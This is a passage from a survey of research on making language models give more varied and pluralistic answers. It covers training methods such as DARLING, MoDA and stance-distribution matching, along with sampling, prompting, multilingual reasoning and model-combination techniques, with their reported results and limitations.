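Another approach rewards a reply for differing from the model's other replies to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called DARLING. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight replies to each prompt. A reward model scores their quality, and a classifier identifies which ones mean the same thing. Each reply's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other replies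 that differ from it in meaning.

Suppose six of the eight replies recommend living nearby, two recommend moving in, and all are equally good. A reply that recommends living nearby differs from two of the other seven, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/7. A reply that recommends moving in differs from six, so its score is multiplied by 6/7, which makes its reward three times as large. Training then makes the model recommend moving in more often. On this question, the reward would push the model towards an even split regardless of how many people hold each view.

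Multiplication also keeps the reward for nonsense low, because a reply with a quality score near zero gets almost no reward, however unusual it is. But a reply expressing a minority view also gets little reward if the reward model gives it a low quality score.

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They measured quality mainly by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's replies to a reference model's, and diversity by the number of different replies per prompt on a test called NoveltyBench. The results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

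| Training | Replies preferred | Different replies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO, a version of DPO that favours unusual good answers | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the variety that ordinary reinforcement learning removed, while also improving quality. Li and colleagues suggest that trying more kinds of answer helps the model find better ones. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the number of different replies rose from 2.95 to 4.26. The diversity scores may be somewhat inflated, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human judgements that NoveltyBench uses.

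The variety it adds is mostly in ideas. When a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon all four times, while the trained one suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. A classifier that can distinguish between shops may also distinguish between opposing advice about parents, but the study didn't measure whose opinions the replies represented.

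*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains a model to reply differently depending on its assigned role. The model is given a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and a reply earns a bonus if its embedding is far from that of the nearest reply by another role. A reply gets this bonus only if its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's replies to the same prompt, and penalties discourage the model from changing language or padding the text. When asked to name a shade of blue 100 times, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, up from 18. Its average accuracy on seven tests of general ability rose by about 10 percentage points, so the training did not visibly reduce quality.

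Without a role number, the model behaves as usual, so a developer can get predictable single answers and request variety only when it is useful. However, a claim and its denial often have very similar embeddings, so this reward does little to encourage opposing answers. A model could score higher by illustrating the same advice with six unrelated stories than by giving conflicting advice.

Both methods spread variety over several replies, so a user who asks once sees only one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to include several perspectives in one answer. Earlier systems did this by using several models and another to summarise their output. An answer with several perspectives is closer to what someone seeking advice needs, as long as the reward doesn't favour long lists of weak options.

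### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues propose a training objective that lets developers specify the mixture of views directly. For a given prompt, let p(s) be the share of the model's replies that express view s, and q(s) the share that the developer wants. Their method maximises the usual RLHF objective, subject to the constraint:

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

A tolerance ε of 0 requires an exact match, and a larger one leaves more room for reward. If ordinary RLHF already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise, a training program can replace the constraint with a penalty of (1/η) × KL(p ‖ q), where a smaller η means a stronger pull towards the target. If p₀(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would give each view, the best possible shares are:

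p*(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = β/(β + η)

The share of replies expressing each view is a compromise between what reward alone would produce and what the developer wants. Among replies that express the same view, the relative probabilities are exactly what they would be under RLHF, so the model can still learn to give the clearest and most accurate version of each view.

Suppose again that judges prefer moving in to living apart by 55 to 45, and that the model starts out recommending each equally often. At β = 20, a model trained with ordinary RLHF recommends moving in 98% of the time. If the developer sets a target of 55%, a model trained with the new objective at the same β recommends it 89% of the time when η = 20 and 59% when η = 1. With η fixed at 1, the share never rises above 60%, however large β is. Under Xiao and colleagues' preference matching, a view can gain probability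 just because people can phrase it in more ways. The new objective prevents this by applying the target to views rather than individual answers.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses AI judges. One decides which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates each reply on a scale from 1 to 7 between two opposing positions. The training program keeps a running count of recent ratings. It then adds to each reply's reward the logarithm of the target share for that reply's rating divided by the rating's recent share. If the target for a rating is 25% but only 5% of recent replies received it, a reply with that rating gets a bonus of ln(5), or about 1.6.

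Dierking and colleagues tested this in two training runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mixture for another. In the first, the share of questions on which the model favoured the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, that share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The relative improvement was smaller in the second run, partly because many questions involved both dimensions, which brought the two goals into conflict.

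These preliminary results show that a developer can train a model towards a single answer on one value and a mixture of answers on another. The researchers compared each final model with its starting point, not with a model trained on the same rewards without the target. Both targets set the share of middle ratings to zero. The judge gives that rating to replies that take both sides seriously, so training discouraged the balanced replies that an Overton-pluralistic model would give. Another target could encourage such replies.

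The test also departed from the theory by pooling replies to all the prompts about the same value, because estimating the mixture of views for every prompt would require many replies to each. A model could meet a pooled target by always telling employees to defer to their managers and always telling adult children to challenge their parents. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that a model shouldn't have to change its position whenever someone repeats a question. But a daughter who asks about her mother would then get the same side every time, so models trained on pooled targets also need good steerability, which the researchers did not measure in these runs.

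AI judges also decided which questions were relevant and whether a view was expressed faithfully. Ghosh and colleagues note that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated measures or expert labels instead of users' experience. People from these families could better judge whether a reply recommending that the youngest son stay at home gives their reasons or only their conclusion.

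## Recovering other views by prompting, sampling and combining models

A finished model may still be able to produce views that rarely appear in its answers. Users and companies can try to bring these out without further training by changing the prompt, the sampling method or the models used. None of these methods can supply content that the models never learned.

### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled, but it has little effect when one option has nearly all the probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose between options at stated odds, such as 70% A and 30% B. On some tasks, the model gave one option over a million times the probability of the next most likely. Producing a 70/30 split from those probabilities would take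 a temperature of nearly 17, but the software allows at most 2. At 2, the second option would appear only about once in 1,100 replies.

High temperatures also produce more nonsense. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found sensible next tokens mixed with senseless ones far down the ranking. A higher temperature makes both more likely. Developers can reduce the nonsense with a cutoff. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and min-p keeps those whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. But where sensible and senseless tokens are mixed, any cutoff either lets in some nonsense or loses some sensible options.

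These small losses build up over a reply. If a strict cutoff removed 10% of the sensible continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12% would remain reachable. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but not enough to remove the problem.

### Asking for something different

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling did little to reduce repetition, and concluded that the problem needs a solution in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a reanalysis of min-p's own human evaluations shows no gain in diversity, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. They tested rewording instead, and gave the 15 models in their metaphor study five variants of the plain request. One variant asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

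The most effective variant described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. With it, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together.

The gain in ideas was much less certain. Another model labelled the core idea of each reply it could classify, and under the strongest variants the most common idea's share of the labelled replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the replies under these variants, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones. Some of the unclassified replies may have contained new ideas that were hard to name, and others may have been muddled, but the researchers did not measure quality. The experiment shows that a prompt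 can make a model's most common answer less frequent, but it is poor evidence that the prompt brings out many new ones.

Peter and colleagues tried something similar on a political question. They asked four commercial models to brainstorm very different solutions to climate change before recommending one. Renewable energy became less dominant, but clean transport became rarer, and most prompts still produced almost no recommendations of alternative economic systems or of social and political approaches. The models still had to give the best solution in one sentence at the end, so they may have considered the other options and rejected them.

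### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of the repetition to judges' taste for familiar text. They propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user or the software asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, then picking one at random according to the stated probabilities. For the question about ageing parents, the model might list living nearby at 40%, moving in at 30%, paid care at 20% and two rarer arrangements at 5% each. The software could pick one in the same way or show the user all five.

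The reasoning behind the method is that a model asked for one answer tends to give the most typical one, while its most typical reply to a request for five is a list with some variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that repeated requests for one travel destination produced almost no variety, but a single request for a distribution named 34 or 35 destinations. The entropy of these distributions was equivalent to that of 16 to 19 equally likely choices.

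The stated probabilities deserve less trust than the list of answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the tests of Verbalized Sampling mainly measured diversity. An appendix compared the probabilities with how often answers appear in a text corpus, but only for closed sets such as countries and programming languages. This comparison only weakly supports a claim that 30% of families would choose to move in together.

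The probabilities may not be needed to get the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers. The score was the total quality of the distinct answers, divided by the highest possible total for a list of that length. With 200 answers to each open-ended request, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with the plain list and 17.5% and 19.6% with two versions of Verbalized Sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 26.1% with the plain list and 25.5% and 23.8% with the two versions. On questions with a fixed set of correct answers, Verbalized Sampling did slightly better than the plain list with Llama at 50 answers, but worse with GPT-4o.

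Asking for long lists produces more varied answers but lowers their quality. When Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers one at a time from randomly chosen models, 13.7 on average were distinct. With lists, 27.8 were distinct, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers also got worse further down the list and were much shorter than those requested singly. A minority view listed tenth might get one careless line, which could lower a reader's opinion of it.

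### Describing opinions instead of sampling them

Most of these tests used creative or everyday requests. Jang and colleagues also tested opinions, using 100 American survey questions with five-point scales. In one condition, GPT-4o answered every question as each of 100 personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, the model responded to a single request to estimate what share of people would choose each option.

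The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the direct estimate. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help.

The personas failed partly because their answers rarely varied. The researchers put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer was identical every time. Real people who share all six traits disagree with each other. A persona prompt can therefore produce a stereotype even when it gives the group's most common answer, because it presents that answer as everyone's.

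The model evidently contained more information about how Americans disagree than its individual answers showed. The survey results are better evidence of this than the paper's tests with stated odds. Describing the distribution had an error of only 0.03 in those tests, but the prompt gave the odds, so the model only had to repeat them. For three open models on another 24 survey questions, describing the distribution had a smaller advantage, with errors of 0.18 to 0.20 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for personas. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the direct estimate on the 100 questions, which is unsurprising because the two requests are nearly the same.

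For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues shuffle the answer options, reword the question and vary where the persona description appears in the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to those in the surveys, so the added variation was not just noise.

Both methods remain "bounded by the model's prior", in the paper's words. A model trained on thousands of articles about American polls may estimate American opinion well but still do poorly for a country with few published surveys, where nobody can check the estimate without running a survey.

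Descriptions can also help someone who wants advice. For example, a daughter could ask which arrangements families in her country choose and why, then ask for help with one of them.

### Naming a country or a group

A user can also name a country and ask for an answer typical of people there. *Demographic Pluralism* tested this with four open models on GlobalOpinionQA. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' answers and those of real respondents was 0.32 to 0.42. Telling the models to consider several viewpoints before answering made the fit worse in three of the four.

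The paper's own method is meant to avoid treating a country as one person. A model first selects the traits that matter for the question, always including age and gender and sometimes education, religion or ethnicity. Software combines these traits into groups using public statistics, and a model removes implausible combinations. Another prompt then generates several different perspectives within each group. The model being tested estimates an answer distribution for each perspective, and the software averages the results.

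This reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29. Demographic knowledge may explain less of the improvement than it seems to, because averaging many overconfident answers produces a flatter distribution whatever the groups are. The researchers report a temperature of 0.1 for the answer probabilities. If the software applied it before reading those probabilities, a 60/40 split would have become about 98/2, and almost any averaging would have helped. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than using the groups' estimated shares of the population, which is odd if the method works by reconstructing the population.

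### Prompting and reasoning in other languages

Another way to vary the context is to translate the question and collect answers in several languages. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared this with keeping the question in English and changing the language of the model's written-out reasoning. They started the reasoning with a short phrase in another language, such as Italian or Hebrew, so that the model continued in that language. A second phrase then switched it back to English for the answer.

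They gave World Values Survey questions to four models and collected 15 answers per question with each method. The table shows the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means the same answer every time and 100 means an even spread over the options:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, temperature 0.6 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| English, temperature 1.0 | 39.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
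| Request for novel answers | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Question in 15 languages | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Raising the temperature had little effect on the first two models. Mixing reasoning languages produced the widest spread in three of the four models. Xu and Zhang say it was best for all four, but asking Qwen3-32B for novel answers produced a wider spread.

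A wider spread of answers isn't necessarily better, since a model that picked options at random would score close to 100. The study also didn't compare the answers with those of any country's respondents. Reasoning in Hebrew might widen the spread by bringing up ideas that are common in Hebrew text, or the model might reason less reliably in Hebrew. On open-ended requests, quality fell by only one or two points out of 100 when models reasoned in other languages, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But quality scores don't measure whether an answer about family duty would be familiar to people in Tel Aviv.

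Mixing reasoning languages also widened the range of countries represented in answers to questions about everyday cultural knowledge, by 4 to 9 points on the same scale. The models must have learned those facts already, but they didn't use some of them when prompted in English.

### Combining models

If one model keeps giving the same answer, a company could send the request to another. Liu and colleagues built a router, a small program that reads a request and predicts which of 18 models will give the best set of varied answers. To train it, they collected 50 answers from each model to each of hundreds of real users' requests, then recorded which model scored highest on each request.

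The best single model scored 23.8% on new requests of the same kind, and the router scored 26.3%. A perfect router would have scored 33.0%, so the models differ in useful ways that are hard to predict. On a different set of requests, the same router did not clearly beat the single model. Taking half the answers from each of two models helped a little, but in a small test, using more than two did not. The scores measure quality and distinctness, so a router trained on them might find ten good gift ideas without finding a second view of family duty.

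Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, instead choose models for their perspectives. They fine-tune small models on text from particular communities, and a larger model uses the comments these models write. To show a range of views, the larger model summarises the comments in one reply. To match a population, the software averages the answer distributions associated with each community. Developers can add another community without retraining the large model, which matters to those who rent a commercial model and can't change it.

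The results depend on the task. In the tests in *Demographic Pluralism*, this method fitted national opinion better than naming the country did for three of the four models, with distances of 0.33 to 0.36. But on health questions, *VITAL* (2025) found that an ordinary prompt covered the range of reasonable views better than Modular Pluralism for every model tested. The community models' comments had left out some of those views, so the summary couldn't restore them. Running several models also adds complexity and delay, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* points out.

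Popular assistants often resemble one another, which limits what a user gains by consulting several. Suppose ten models each mention a view in 2% of their replies. Asking each of them once gives an 18% chance of seeing the view at least once, the same as asking one of them ten times. If one of the ten was trained differently and mentions the view half the time, the chance rises to 58%, so a single model with different training can help more than many similar ones.

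In Peter and colleagues' climate study, ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for questions about climate, mentioned most solutions about as often as base models did. The commercial models matched the base models less closely, with or without brainstorming. ClimateGPT still differed from the base models on some topics, especially alternative economic systems. The researchers conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but results from one specialised model on one subject are limited evidence for this.

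### Better prompts or different training

Jiang and colleagues wanted a solution that requires no effort from users. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that companies can put the necessary instructions in a system prompt or rewrite requests automatically. This would spare users the effort, but it leaves the company to decide which questions deserve several views. Longer lists also cost more to generate and take longer to read.

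Jang and colleagues' tests with stated odds provide the best evidence for changing the training. In the Olmo 2 family, the average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. They suggest rewarding groups of replies instead of single ones, but did not try it.

In *PRISM*, which is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several different answers to each prompt. They added random noise to the internal representation of a few special tokens, so that the models learned to write different kinds of answer depending on the noise. On two creative writing tests with two models, the trained models' stories were about as varied as those from Verbalized Sampling and scored 6 to 9 points higher for quality, out of 100. Verbalized Sampling still improved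 both variety and quality over the original models, without any training. Some of the trained models' advantage came from being trained on stories written by other models.

*Demographic Pluralism* found that, on new questions, its prompts came closer to survey results than fine-tuning on real survey distributions did for three of the four models. Fine-tuning was clearly better for the fourth. The fine-tuned models' distance from the surveys ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, while the distance with prompts stayed between 0.27 and 0.29.

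For default collapse, a company has good reason to try prompts first. They are cheap, and the company can withdraw them the same day if they bring back insults or dangerous advice along with the missing views. Prompts are less promising when a model can no longer recognise the view a user asks for. This happened to some of the models that Dierking and colleagues trained towards one side of a value, and those models needed further training. When a model never learned the content, developers have to add it to the training data or let the model search for it. Otherwise users have to supply it in every conversation.
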